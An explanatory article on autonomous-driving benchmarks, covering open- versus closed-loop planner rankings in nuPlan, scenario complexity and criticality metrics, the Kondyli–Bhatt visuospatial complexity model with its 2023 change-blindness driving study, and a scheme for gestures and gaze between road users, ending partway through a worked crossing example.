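# Benchmarks for human-centred autonomous driving and the measurement of scenario complexity

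## What driving benchmarks test and what "complexity" means

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving without a human driver, whereas driver assistance needs a person to supervise it. According to a legal text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's database of law, only an ADS can manage all the situations reasonably expected within its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for.

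Road driving alone can't show that an autonomous driving system is safe, because statistical evidence would take billions of kilometres (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025, *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*). Developers therefore test on selected stretches of driving, mostly in simulation, where they can stage the rare and dangerous cases that real-world datasets often lack (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025, *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving*).

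A benchmark is a fixed set of such tests with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Many benchmarks include little of what makes driving among people hard, such as a glance, a wave or an unclear right of way. In 2020 Vasiliki Kondyli, Mehul Bhatt and Jakob Suchan proposed measuring how complex a driving scene is for a person, and using that measure to build and grade benchmarks. Their proposal raises the questions of whether anyone can measure complexity well enough to rank benchmarks, and what a regulator would need before relying on the ranking.

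### One left turn, from recording to score

A car is waiting to turn left at a junction in a country that drives on the right. A van is approaching from the opposite direction, and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb of the street the car is about to enter. Engineers call this an unprotected turn because there is no green arrow to hold back oncoming traffic. The turning car is the ego vehicle, the one under test. Its planner is the software that decides its path and speed, including whether to go before or after the van and whether to stop for the pedestrian. The operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions the system is designed for, determines whether the turn belongs in the test. If the system is designed for dry city streets, the same turn in snow is outside its ODD.

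A scene is a snapshot of all this at one moment, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. Putze, de Graaff and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes*, take these definitions from an international standard and distinguish scenario classes from concrete scenarios. A class, such as "left turn at an unsignalised intersection", usually contains infinitely many scenarios. A scenario is concrete only once every speed and position has a value.

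A dataset is a collection of recorded driving. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that it becomes a planning benchmark only when someone specifies what the planner receives, what it must output, which scenarios count and in what mix, how to score the output and how to compare the scores. nuPlan is both a dataset and a benchmark. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) recorded 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, identified 73 types of scenario and scored a planning competition on 14 of them, including "starting left turn" and "waiting for pedestrian to cross". They left night and heavy rain out of the dataset because those conditions would have degraded their automatic labelling, so a nuPlan score does not measure performance in those parts of an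 operational design domain (ODD).

Open-loop testing compares the planner's proposed path with the recorded one. Suppose the recorded driver let an oncoming van pass and the planner proposes to go first. The planner loses marks for the distance between the two paths, but the recording continues unchanged. In closed-loop testing, the simulated car follows the proposed path. It may end up stopped across the oncoming lane, a position that appears nowhere in the recording, and the planner has to get it out.

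Closed-loop tests also differ in whether other road users replay their recorded movements or react. In nuPlan's reactive mode, vehicles react but pedestrians and cyclists still replay their recorded movements, because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged their behaviour often uncooperative and hard to model. If a recorded pedestrian stood at the kerb while the driver went past, a planner that stops to give way will get no response, however long it waits, so the test omits the negotiation that makes the turn hard for a person.

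The choice between open-loop and closed-loop testing can reverse a ranking of planners. Karnchanachari and colleagues scored several planners from 0 to 1, where higher is better. These included UrbanDriver, which learned to imitate human drivers, and a rule-based planner that follows the lane centre and keeps its distance from whatever is in front.

| Scenario type | UrbanDriver, open loop | Rule-based, open loop | UrbanDriver, closed loop | Rule-based, closed loop |
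|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Starting left turn | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Waiting for pedestrian to cross | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The imitation planner beats the rule-based planner in every open-loop comparison here but loses to it in every closed-loop one. Karnchanachari and colleagues concede that some of the rule-based planner's lead may come from the simulated traffic, which follows similar rules. But the rule-based planner also leads, 0.73 to 0.68, when the traffic replays the recording. In closed loop, both planners score far below their own averages when a pedestrian is about to cross.

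Guan and colleagues trace the disagreement to the structure of the tests. An open-loop test scores the planner only in situations that a human driver got into, and it often penalises a good choice that differs from the driver's. Better open-loop metrics narrow the gap. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, gathered published results for systems tested both ways. Across seven systems, distance from the recorded drive had no significant relation to closed-loop performance (a rank correlation of −0.36, where 1 means identical order). A newer open-loop score, which combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort, had a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. That is a small sample, and one system, SafeDrive, fell from third place in open loop to fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving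 too slowly.

Even two closed-loop benchmarks can disagree. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), the textbook planner that did best on the HUGSIM simulator scored 81.6 on nuPlan's standard test set, where another textbook planner scored 90.0. (nuPlan supplied the true positions of objects and HUGSIM did not, so more than the scenarios had changed.)

### Three meanings of "human-centred"

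Calling a driving benchmark "human-centred" can mean that it represents the people around the vehicle. nuPlan does this in little detail. Its object tracks describe a pedestrian at the kerb as a box with a size, a heading and a speed, so they don't show whether the pedestrian makes eye contact.

"Human-centred" may instead mean that people judge the driving. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset of rare events, gives planners higher scores when their paths agree with those that human raters preferred.

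A human driver can also be the standard of comparison. *nuReasoning* (2026) bases half of its weighted score on similarity to the recorded human drive. UN News (2026) reports that a UN regulation sets a more abstract standard, requiring driving that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they apply this comparison, and it does not presume that any one approach is better.

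These meanings are independent of one another. A planner can match a human driver to the centimetre on a road with nobody on it.

### Six kinds of scenario metric

De Gelder and colleagues sort measurements of scenarios into six kinds in their review for SUNRISE, a European project on safety assurance for automated vehicles.

| Kind | What it measures | For the left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether the description holds all the information an analysis needs | A file without the van's speed is incomplete |
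| Criticality | The risk in the scenario | Seconds until car and van collide if both keep their speed and heading |
| Coverage | How much of the ODD a set of scenarios addresses | Whether the set also has the turn at dusk, or with a cyclist |
| Diversity | How much scenarios differ from one another | Two hundred near-identical turns add little |
| Exposure | How likely a vehicle is to meet the scenario | Such turns per hour of real driving |
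| Complexity | How much the scenario challenges a human driver or an ADS | The combined demands of van, pedestrian and parked cars |

Coverage and diversity describe a set of scenarios, while the other four can describe a single one. A high complexity score therefore can't substitute for coverage, because a thousand complex scenarios could all be versions of the same junction. De Gelder and colleagues cite a proposal that a usable coverage metric should be a percentage, and that testers should realistically be able to reach 100%. Kilometres driven, which companies like to quote, meets neither requirement.

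### Complexity against criticality

In one scenario, a car drives through a crowded market street at 5 km/h. Shoppers step off the kerb, a trader drags a crate across the road, a stall half hides a child, and nobody has a clear right of way. In another, a car travels at 130 km/h on a motorway that is empty except for one car doing 100 km/h, which swings into its lane 12 metres ahead.

The market scenario is complex but hardly critical, since the car can stop almost at once. The motorway scenario is very simple, with one car making one move, but it is critical because the gap closes at 8.3 metres per second, which leaves a time to collision of 1.4 seconds.

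Time to collision alone wouldn't separate the two scenes, though, because a shopper standing two metres in front of the creeping car also gives 1.4 seconds. If the car starts braking one second late, it must brake at about 1.6 m/s² in the market, which is a gentle stop, but at about 9.5 m/s² on the motorway, which is close to the limit for tyres on a dry road. De Gelder and colleagues conclude that no single criticality metric suits every scenario.

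*Identification of Challenging Highway-Scenarios for the Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Ponn, Breitfuß et al., 2020) distinguishes a scenario's complexity, which a tester can rate in advance regardless of who is driving, from its criticality, which depends on how the ego vehicle behaves and is known only after the scenario has been run. The paper's complexity score is a weighted sum of 13 attributes, such as the number of surrounding vehicles and how predictable they are, taken at the scenario's worst moment.

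In highD, a set of drone recordings of motorway traffic, Ponn and colleagues examined one vehicle that other researchers had used as an example of a critical situation. They scored the scenario at 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost exactly the average, because the traffic was moving at about 20 km/h and the driver had room to swerve. The situation became critical because the driver handled it poorly.

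Complexity and criticality still tend to rise together. Ponn and colleagues ran a simple automated driving function through 650 scenarios each of the lowest, average and highest complexity. After excluding runs with accidents that the function did not cause, they counted 2 accidents in 645 runs (0.3%), 13 in 595 (2.2%) and 22 in 416 (5.3%). This is decent evidence that the complexity score measures something real. It slightly overstates the link, though, because one of the score's 13 attributes is how soon the ego vehicle must brake to avoid an accident, which is already a measure of criticality. They also had to discard more than a third of the most complex runs, because the surrounding vehicles replayed a recording and couldn't avoid a car that drove differently from the original.

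### Difficulty for whom?

Researchers share no accepted definition of complexity, as de Gelder and colleagues note. Their working definition, the challenge to a human driver or an ADS, combines two kinds of difficulty that may differ. Engineers interviewed for *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023) warned that what is critical for people may not be as critical for automated vehicles, and vice versa. In practice, "complexity" covers difficulty for a person, difficulty for a machine, and the richness of the scene.

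In *DEV*, Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025) define complexity relative to a human driver, as the share of perceptual, cognitive and physical resources the driver would need to drive safely in a given setting. The definition is clear, but they admit that how to compute this share remains an open question.

Difficulty for a machine is easier to measure, because researchers can use planners' failures. *Test14-hard*, a subset of nuPlan, consists of 280 scenarios in which rule-based planners struggle. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) adds a harder set, the 68 scenarios in which one learned planner crashed. Such sets are useful for finding weaknesses, but they show what was hard for those planners, and the next planner may fail in different scenarios. A measure built from failures also cannot be said to have predicted them.

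Richness can be measured without reference to a driver. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes work that computes complexity from the route length and the number of lanes, map edges and vehicles. But counting these features ignores how relevant each one is. Halin and colleagues observe that a group of people chatting on the pavement may add less complexity than one pedestrian walking towards a crossing.

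The richness of a scene can be a misleading measure of how difficult a driving task is for a person. De Gelder and colleagues describe a 2010 formula that was meant to capture this difficulty. It adds the number of acts the driver must perform to the number of ways to perform the task, then multiplies the sum by the number of external stimuli. A left turn with four acts, two ways and five stimuli scores 30. If four friends are talking outside a café and each counts as an additional stimulus, the score rises to 54, although the turn is no harder. The visuospatial complexity that Kondyli, Bhatt and Suchan proposed is also meant to reflect difficulty for a person and starts from the richness of the scene, so it must also account for the difference between the two.

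### Ranking scenarios and ranking benchmarks

The least demanding use of a complexity measure is to rank scenarios within one benchmark, where they share the same format and labels and the score only has to get their order right. Such a ranking is needed because, according to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025), nuPlan's standard test set is mostly low-interaction driving that basic lane-following can often solve, so a good average on it is weak evidence about the hard cases. BehaviorBench, from *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), has two sets of 1,000 scenarios that together cover routine and highly interactive driving.

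Comparing whole benchmarks is the larger goal, but it is much harder because datasets label different things. If one dataset records where pedestrians are looking and another doesn't, a complexity score that counts such signals will rate the second as simpler only because it lacks those labels.

Someone also has to reduce thousands of scores to one. Ponn and colleagues scored 67,455 highD scenarios and found 8 to be highly complex. Removing those eight would barely change the average, yet they may be the ones a tester most wants. Counting scenario types doesn't solve this problem, because Ponn and colleagues found much the same spread of complexity in all nine of their types.

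## The visuospatial complexity model and its test on human drivers

In *Towards a Human-Centred Cognitive Model of Visuospatial Complexity in Everyday Driving*, Kondyli, Bhatt and Suchan (2020) use "visuospatial complexity" to mean the amount, variety, arrangement and movement of what a person sees while acting in a scene. Their model starts as a list of features that earlier research had linked to visual attention. They planned to measure how much each feature matters through experiments, then use the results to build a computer model that could score single scenarios and whole datasets.

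### Why they wanted a new kind of benchmark

They criticise driving research for concentrating on speed and steering. They accept that a vehicle has to get both right, but a vehicle that shares a street with people must also interpret what those people are doing, and after an accident someone may need to reconstruct what the software detected and why it acted as it did. They write that, despite large investments in self-driving vehicles, researchers had barely addressed human-machine interaction, human-centred design or standardisation. They expected the industry, like medical computing and computer-aided engineering, to need agreed ways to represent and exchange data, and agreed benchmarks that reflect what people expect of the technology.

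In support, Kondyli and colleagues cite 20 propositions on automated and connected driving drawn up by an ethics commission of Germany's federal transport ministry. In their summary, the propositions cover safety, utilitarian considerations, human rights, legal liability, transparency, data management and privacy. They argue that to put such principles into practice, regulators need technology that interprets scenes in human terms and benchmarks to test it. Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan similarly argue in *Driven by Commonsense* (2020) that software that can explain its interpretation of a scene is essential to meeting legal and ethical responsibilities.

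The appeal to ethics supports the general aim better than it supports this particular measure. A complexity score is not obviously relevant to privacy or liability. It could help with safety, since a tester who knows which scenes are demanding can check how a system drives in them, but the researchers themselves made the connection between the commission's principles and a visual complexity score.

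The research focuses on low-speed driving in busy towns, where road users settle many conflicts by looking and gesturing. It catalogues those signals separately from the complexity model, which covers the surroundings in which a driver has to spot them.

### Quantitative, structural and dynamic attributes

The model has three groups of attributes. Quantitative attributes are mostly things that someone could count or measure in a single video frame. They include the width, depth and height of the street, and its clutter, meaning the number of objects, the variety of their colours and shapes, their density and their number of edges. They also include brightness, saliency (how strongly an object stands out from its surroundings) and the similarity between a target and its background. For example, a cyclist in a grey coat is harder to find against a grey wall than against a white one.

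Structural attributes describe how the elements relate to one another in space. Kondyli and colleagues list repetition, symmetry, order, regularity, grouping, openness (the ratio of empty to full space) and homogeneity (whether the elements are all of one kind). Much of this list comes from research on architecture and urban design.

Structure can offset clutter. Twenty identical, evenly spaced lamp posts add twenty objects to the count, but a driver can take them in as one row. A child standing between two of them breaks the pattern. Earlier studies had linked repetition, symmetry, order and grouping to lower complexity, and Kondyli, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *How do drivers mitigate the effects of naturalistic visual complexity?*, describe such structure as scaffolding that supports perception. They also discuss the possibility that the relation between complexity and perception follows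 an inverted U, with people perceiving and remembering best at moderate levels. In that case, an almost empty road could be harder to attend to than a moderately busy one, and ranking scenes by richness would give a different order from ranking them by difficulty.

Dynamic attributes cover the number of moving people and objects, their speed and direction, and flicker (abrupt changes in brightness or colour). People notice moving objects even when they aren't looking for them, so a parked car that pulls out is more noticeable than one that stays parked.

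Kondyli and colleagues also note that the same surroundings can seem more complex to a driver moving through them faster. This makes it difficult to treat complexity as independent of the driver, as Ponn and colleagues do for motorways, because a planner can reduce the complexity by slowing down.

Familiarity, working memory and the nature of the driving task also affect what people see, and the 2020 model leaves all of them out. A resident and a visitor would therefore get the same score for the same junction, although the resident knows where pedestrians tend to cross.

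### Two streets and no formula

The attributes are easiest to understand when applied to actual streets. The two below are invented.

| Attribute | Avenue | Old-town lane |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 30 metres wide, with a long view | 6 metres wide, with a bend after 40 metres |
| Number of objects | 60, mostly trees and parked cars | 25 |
| Variety | Three kinds of object | Almost every object different |
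| Order and repetition | Evenly spaced rows | None |
| Symmetry | Left side mirrors the right | None |
| Openness | High | Low |
| Motion | Two cars in their lanes | A cyclist and two pedestrians |
| Flicker | None | A flashing shop sign |

The avenue has more objects than the lane, but they stand in regular rows, while the lane's objects are in no particular arrangement and more of them are moving. Most drivers would probably find the lane harder. The 2020 model can't be used to confirm this, because it has no weights for its attributes and no formula for combining them.

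The ranking can depend on the missing weights. Suppose someone scores each street from 0 to 10, giving the avenue 8 for its number of objects, 9 for order and 2 for motion, and the lane 4, 1 and 3. A simple formula might add objects and motion, then subtract order multiplied by some weight. With a weight of 0.1, the avenue scores 9.1 and the lane 6.9, but with a weight of 0.5, the avenue scores 5.5 and the lane 6.5, which makes the lane more complex. Both weights are consistent with the claim that order reduces complexity.

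Even a full set of weights might not be enough to measure complexity, which Kondyli and colleagues say depends on interactions between attributes as well as on each one separately. For example, a scene with little clutter can still be highly complex if it lacks order. A plain weighted sum, such as the one Ponn and colleagues used for motorways, would miss these interactions.

### The plan to find the weights

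To find the weights, the researchers built virtual streets whose attributes they could control. They arranged variants of one urban environment in a matrix, where each successive row adds an attribute of the street itself and each successive column adds an attribute of the objects in it. Each scene keeps the attributes of the scenes before it, so the most complex variants are furthest from the starting corner.

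The matrix gives a provisional scale based on earlier findings about each attribute separately. Kondyli and colleagues say that experiments would have to confirm or reject it. But the cumulative design makes the weights harder to find. If no scene contains the third attribute without the second, an experiment can measure the third's effect only in streets that already have the second.

They then added incidents to these streets. Guided by a German insurance association's accident research, they chose four scenarios from online footage and planned to rebuild each at four levels of complexity. In one scenario, a pedestrian crosses a quiet street where there is no marked crossing. The pedestrian checks the traffic, steps out without looking, exchanges a glance with a driver and then crosses the next lane, again without looking. The participant has to find the pedestrian and work out what they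 are doing.

How quickly and accurately participants do so would be one measure of a scene's complexity. The others come from eye tracking. Eyes move in jumps, called saccades, between brief rests, called fixations. Kondyli and colleagues proposed to treat a late first saccade as a sign of confusion, a large number of fixations as a sign of inefficient search, and long fixations as a sign of difficulty in processing what the participant is looking at. The length of the last saccade before the target would indicate how noticeable the target was in peripheral vision. They would then correlate each attribute with each measure. They expected clutter to correlate with poor search more strongly than size or structure would, and structure generally to help.

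A year later, Kondyli and Bhatt (2021) reported a first result in *Cognitive Modelling of Visuospatial Complexity in the Streetscape*. They found that the four levels correlated with how well people searched the scenes, and that the groups of attributes contributed differently to the effect. Evidence of this kind is necessary to support the model, but the one-page conference abstract gives no correlation values or weights, so nobody could use it to score the avenue and the lane. The abstract describes a sample dataset as still in progress.

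### The 2023 experiment

The fullest test of the model is the 2023 study by Kondyli and colleagues, which used change blindness, the failure to notice a change in a scene that is in view. Eighty-five people completed a simulated drive, but the researchers excluded five from the analysis for reasons such as technical problems and incomplete data. The remaining 80 were aged 17 to 45, with an average age of 25. Of these, 59 were male and 87% had a driving licence.

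Each participant sat in a car seat with a steering wheel and pedals, wearing a virtual-reality headset that tracked their eyes. Spoken directions guided them through a town with a speed limit of 30 km/h. The researchers had used the model to design three environments along the route, with low, medium and high complexity. Three groups of participants drove through them in different orders: low, medium, high; medium, high, low; and high, low, medium. This kept practice and tiredness from always affecting the same complexity level.

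Along the way 72 changes occurred, which the researchers divided into three types:

- A behaviour-relevant change affects the driving. For example, a pedestrian who is walking alongside the car suddenly turns towards the street.
- A behaviour-irrelevant change also involves a road user but doesn't affect the driving. A pedestrian on the pavement falls to the ground, for instance.
- A property change is an unrealistic alteration to an object, such as a tree that changes size or a parked car that changes colour.

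The 72 changes came in 36 pairs, twelve at each level of complexity. In each pair, a road user's behaviour changed and a property change followed 0, 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds later. Participants pressed a button on the right of the steering wheel when they noticed a behaviour change and one on the left when they noticed a property change. A press counted only if it came within 4.1 seconds of the change.

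Participants detected 55.9% of the changes. A footnote in Kondyli and colleagues (2023) describes this figure as a share of button presses, but the main text says that participants missed the other 44.1% of changes, which fits the rest of the paper. Participants detected 36.6% of the property changes, which implies that they detected about 75% of the behaviour changes. The main analysis found no significant overall effect of the type of change, yet an appendix reports a very large difference between behaviour and property changes. The researchers warn against comparing the two types directly, because the property change always came second in its pair.

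### Which changes drivers missed

Detection fell as complexity rose. Kondyli and colleagues give the falls for each type of change as percentages, but the definition behind them is faulty. According to a footnote in Kondyli and colleagues (2023), the rate of change is the previous value divided by the current value. Dividing one detection rate by another always gives a positive number, and the paper's rates are negative:

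| Type of change | Low to medium complexity | Medium to high complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-relevant | −3.9% | −9.02% |
| Behaviour-irrelevant | −4.8% | −22.7% |
| Property | −7% | −15% |

These falls might be in percentage points or relative to the earlier rate. If drivers had detected 70% of some type of change at medium complexity, a fall of 22.7 percentage points would leave 47.3%, while a relative fall of 22.7% would leave 54.1%. The figures can therefore be used safely only to compare one type of change with another.

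A separate test supports that comparison. It directly compared each driver's detection rates for relevant and irrelevant changes in behaviour, so it doesn't depend on the faulty formula. In the low and medium environments, participants detected both kinds of change about equally well, with no significant difference at either level. In the high environment, they detected relevant changes significantly better, by 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call a large effect.

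The most complex street made drivers much worse at noticing things that didn't matter to their driving, but only somewhat worse at noticing things that did. Kondyli and colleagues explain this with perceptual load theory, which holds that a demanding scene uses up spare attention and leaves less for whatever is irrelevant to the task. Drivers focused the attention they had on people who might get in their way.

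Visibility may explain part of the gap. A pedestrian who turns out of a crowd towards the road becomes easier to see, whereas one who falls over in a crowd may be hidden behind other people. This difference would be small on a quiet street and larger on a busy one, which matches the results.

Eye tracking also offers some evidence that attention was involved. In the second before a relevant change, drivers spent an average of 26.3 milliseconds looking at the person who was about to act, compared with 12.2 milliseconds before an irrelevant one. The researchers call this anticipatory gaze. They had designed the two types of change not to differ noticeably beforehand, so something in the person's position or posture must have given drivers a hint, possibly the direction the person faced. *Modulation of visual attention by task-relevant information during simulated driving*, from McMaster University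 and the University of Granada, reports that drivers in a simulator attended more to roadside pedestrians who faced the road than to those who faced away, but not when the viewpoint stayed still.

Participants sometimes looked at a change without noticing it. They looked directly at the site of 60.2% of the changes. When they looked there for more than 100 milliseconds both before and after a change and still didn't press the button, the researchers counted a "looked-but-failed-to-see" error. The average error rate was 31.2%. In the high-complexity environment, the rate fell for irrelevant behaviour and for property changes. For relevant changes, it stayed at about 26% at every level of complexity.

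The changes in that 26% could have led to an accident, but Kondyli and colleagues suggest that in some of these cases the driver saw the pedestrian, braked and dealt with the situation without ever thinking of it as a "change" to report. Braking would therefore be better evidence than button presses of how hard a street is to drive, and the researchers left that further analysis of driving behaviour for a separate publication.

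Timing also affected detection. Participants detected 24.8% of property changes that coincided with a change in behaviour, compared with 43.8% of those that came two seconds later. Detection was lowest, at 15.2%, with a four-second gap, but the researchers set this result aside as an outlier because the preceding events in those pairs were unusually long. Two events in quick succession are thus harder to follow than the same two events spread out, even on the same street with the same number of objects. The 2020 list of attributes includes motion and flicker but not how closely events follow one another.

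### How drivers compensated

Drivers also drove more slowly, looked around more widely and were more selective about what they attended to, a combination Kondyli and colleagues call "attentional compensation". The drivers' averages for the three environments were as follows.

| Measure | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 26 | 25 | 18 |
| Time to complete (minutes) | 5.56 | 5.57 | 6.87 |
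| Brake presses | 632 | 536 | 358 |
| Fixations per minute | 214 | 176 | 191 |
| Total fixations | 729 | 584 | 884 |

Some of these numbers are inconsistent or implausible. The three routes were equally long, so a fall in speed from 26 to 18 km/h should have added about 44% to the driving time, but the recorded time rose by only 24%. The brake count for the low-complexity street averages nearly two presses a second over the whole drive, which suggests that the software logged something other than separate presses of the pedal. A rate of 214 fixations a minute for 5.56 minutes would give about 1,190 fixations, well above the reported total of 729.

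The directions of these differences are more reliable than their sizes. Drivers slowed down on the most complex street, as measured by both speed and time. They also made the most fixations there, but their number of fixations per minute did not differ significantly from that on either of the other streets, so the additional fixations came from the extra time that slowing down gave them.

A rough calculation shows how much slowing down can help. If the complex street has twice as many objects per metre as the simple one, a driver travelling at the same speed on both would pass twice as many per second on the complex street. Slowing from 26 to 18 km/h there reduces this to about 1.4 times as many, which removes more than half of the added load per second.

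The 2020 plan treated long fixations as a sign of difficulty. In the 2023 experiment, fixations were shorter on the most complex street, which the researchers interpreted as exploration, with drivers looking at more places for less time each. That is plausible, but it means a future complexity score can't use fixation length as a simple gauge, because long and short fixations may both indicate difficulty.

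The reduced braking needs similarly careful interpretation because it came with lower speed, and someone already travelling at 18 km/h has less need to brake. Fewer brake presses therefore do not necessarily mean easier driving. Ranking the three streets by braking alone would reverse the designed order.

The main lesson for benchmarks is that a complex scene is not necessarily difficult to drive through. The busiest street had a high visual load, but drivers partly controlled how much they had to handle at once, and they maintained their performance on the part of the task that mattered for safety. If a benchmark counted every missed change equally, missing a tree that changed size would count as much as missing a pedestrian stepping towards the road, and the busiest street would look harder to drive than it was.

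An ADS could also slow down in such a street, but a benchmark that penalises slow driving might lower its score for doing so, even though slowing down served human drivers well. Wang and colleagues blame such penalties for SafeDrive's drop in rank. A scoring rule could avoid this problem by comparing the planner's speed with the speed careful drivers choose in the same scene.

### How far the findings extend

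The experiment shows that three preset bundles of features had different effects on people, but not which features were responsible. According to an appendix in Kondyli and colleagues (2023), the bundles differed in the number, size and colour of objects, the width of the street, its symmetry and repetition, and the number, speed and direction of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. All of these changed together, so the results can't be used to set the weights that the 2020 model lacks.

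Kondyli and colleagues suggest that drivers slowed down to give themselves time to look. But more vehicles and pedestrians on a street also slow a car by getting in its way, and the published averages don't separate the two effects. Varying the scenery while keeping the traffic the same would help to distinguish them.

The low and medium levels were hard to distinguish. Drivers took practically the same time on both, and the biggest drops in detection came between medium and high. The speed limit may have hidden a difference, because drivers averaged 26 and 25 km/h under a 30 km/h limit and had little room to go faster on the easier street. Still, the evidence supports a scale that separates a very busy street from two calmer ones, though ranking thousands of scenarios would require finer distinctions.

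The cap also confines the results to slow town driving, where compensating is relatively easy. A driver merging onto a motorway can't slow to 18 km/h to look around. The researchers also kept the events at a safe distance so that an accident was unlikely, so the experiment has no crash rate to compare with the complexity levels.

The sample included nobody over 45, so the study can't show how older drivers cope, and Kondyli and colleagues list age among the factors that affect visual attention. They also left driving experience out of the analysis because the groups were too uneven. Every participant knew that changes were coming and had practised spotting them, which is not how people normally drive. The researchers say that virtual-reality studies must be repeated on real roads before anyone can responsibly generalise from them.

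Applying the findings to machines is a bigger step, which this experiment didn't test because no planner drove the three streets. A person must choose where to look, so a crowded pavement on the left draws attention away from the right. A vehicle with cameras on all sides doesn't face that choice in the same way. It may have trouble with things that people find easy, such as an unusual vehicle on an otherwise empty road, where the complexity score would be low. *Evaluating Artificial Vision in AI Systems* (Kondyli and Bhatt, 2021) proposed using an analysis of complexity and interaction to evaluate artificial vision, but such a scheme needs evidence that it tracks machines' failures.

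In the meantime, the data could serve a more modest purpose, as a first estimate of what a competent human driver notices on busy streets. Testers need to know this when such a driver is the standard of comparison. A benchmark could test whether an ADS responds to the same pedestrians at least as reliably. Setting a pass mark would require better data, collected from experienced drivers and with braking counted as a response.

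### Later work on the model

In a 2025 conference abstract, *Change Blindness and Anticipation in Naturalistic Driving*, Kondyli and Bhatt reported on a larger virtual-reality study. In it, 150 participants drove through a town of varying complexity and dealt with overtaking, pedestrian crossings and objects that blocked their view. The underlying complexity model now included interactions between road users as well as visual and spatial features.

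The main finding, as in the 2023 experiment, is that high visuospatial complexity made drivers miss more events, and that they compensated by prioritising critical ones. Detection was also worse when events followed each other within about a second or lasted between five and ten seconds. Visual cues helped drivers to anticipate events, detect them and react faster. The 2023 study had found a clear drop in performance only when two changes happened at once, so the result for events a second apart is new and adds to the case for including time in the model. The abstract has no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much worse drivers did in the complex scenes. It is also unclear whether the larger sample included older people.

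As of January 2026, Lund University's *Vasiliki Kondyli*, a list of the researcher's publications, included no full paper on the 150-person study. The newest entries on driving are the abstract and 2024 work on how the timing and duration of events affect attention. None of them presents a computed version of the complexity model.

On the software side, Suchan and colleagues (2025) present a general framework for visual commonsense reasoning, which infers what is happening in a scene from what a camera records. Autonomous driving is one of the framework's applications, and the emphasis is on producing explanations that people can follow. This addresses part of the 2020 complaint, but a developer who wants to compare two driving datasets still has only the list of attributes and must choose the weights.

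## Gestures, gaze and other signals between road users

The visuospatial model describes the street a driver sees, but not what the people there are trying to tell the driver. If a pedestrian at the kerb waves a car through, the added movement raises a count of visual features, but the driver's task gets easier because the pedestrian has settled who goes first.

In *Multimodality on the Road*, Kondyli and Bhatt (2020) call for benchmarks based on naturalistic interaction, the way people behave on ordinary streets, and want regulators to use them when checking that vehicles comply with the law. They argue that road users resolve ambiguous situations mostly without words, that no set of signals is accepted everywhere, and that failures of communication cause a great many accidents. Such benchmarks are also needed because, if nobody in a test waves, nods or looks at the car, a planner that can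 interpret people's signals will score the same as one that treats people as moving obstacles.

### A scheme for roadside signals

The scheme starts with seven channels, or modalities: head movements, facial expressions, gestures, body posture, gaze, speech, and other sounds such as horns and engines. Multimodal interaction uses several of them together. This helps because each channel fails in different conditions. A horn can be heard in fog, but it may be unclear whom it is for, while a nod is easy to direct at one person but hard to see through a windscreen. Kondyli and Bhatt cite research in which people used more channels as their task got harder, so signalling through many channels may indicate a difficult scene.

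Road users' signals are either explicit or implicit. An explicit signal, such as a wave, is meant to communicate. An implicit signal is a practical action that others can interpret, as when a driver slows down and a pedestrian takes this as an offer to go first.

Signals can be formal or informal. Traffic rules define the meaning of formal signals, such as a cyclist's outstretched arm or an officer's raised hand. The meaning of informal signals, such as a wave of thanks, depends on context and local custom.

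Some signals don't fit neatly into these categories. Kondyli and Bhatt list the horn as both a formal signal and an informal one that can express etiquette, displeasure or gratitude, so an annotator needs to know the situation to classify it. Eye contact causes a bigger problem because they call it implicit in their general description but explicit in their analysis of one scenario, so two careful annotators could follow the scheme and label the same glance differently. Annotators could count eye contact as explicit only when someone means to communicate by it, but they would then have to judge that intention from a few frames of video.

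The last part of the scheme grades how far two people are aware of each other's attention:

- **Individual:** a driver sees a pedestrian.
- **Monitoring:** the driver also sees what the pedestrian is attending to, such as a phone.
- **Common:** the driver sees that the pedestrian's attention now includes the driver.
- **Mutual:** their eyes meet, but neither is trying to communicate.
- **Joint:** they communicate, for example when their eyes meet and the driver nods.

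### One crossing, second by second

A pedestrian wants to cross a street with no marked crossing. A car is 40 metres away, approaching at 30 km/h. After two seconds, the driver starts braking gently, at 2 m/s². The timings here are invented because Kondyli and Bhatt give the order of events in their scenarios but no clock times.

| Time | Pedestrian | Driver | Level of attention | Car's distance and speed |
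|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Checks the traffic | Sees the pedestrian | Individual | 40 m, 30 km/h |
| 1 s | Looks away, at a phone | Notices this | Monitoring | 32 m, 30 km/h |
| 2 s | Still looks at the phone | Starts to brake | Monitoring | 23 m, 30 km/h |
| 3 s | Looks up at the car | Notices the look | Common | 16 m, 23 km/h |
| 4 s | Meets the driver's eyes | Nods | Joint | 11 m, 16 km/h |
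| 5 s | Steps off the kerb | Keeps braking | Joint | 7 m, 8 km/h |
| 6 s | Crosses | Has almost stopped | Joint | 6 m, 1 km/h |

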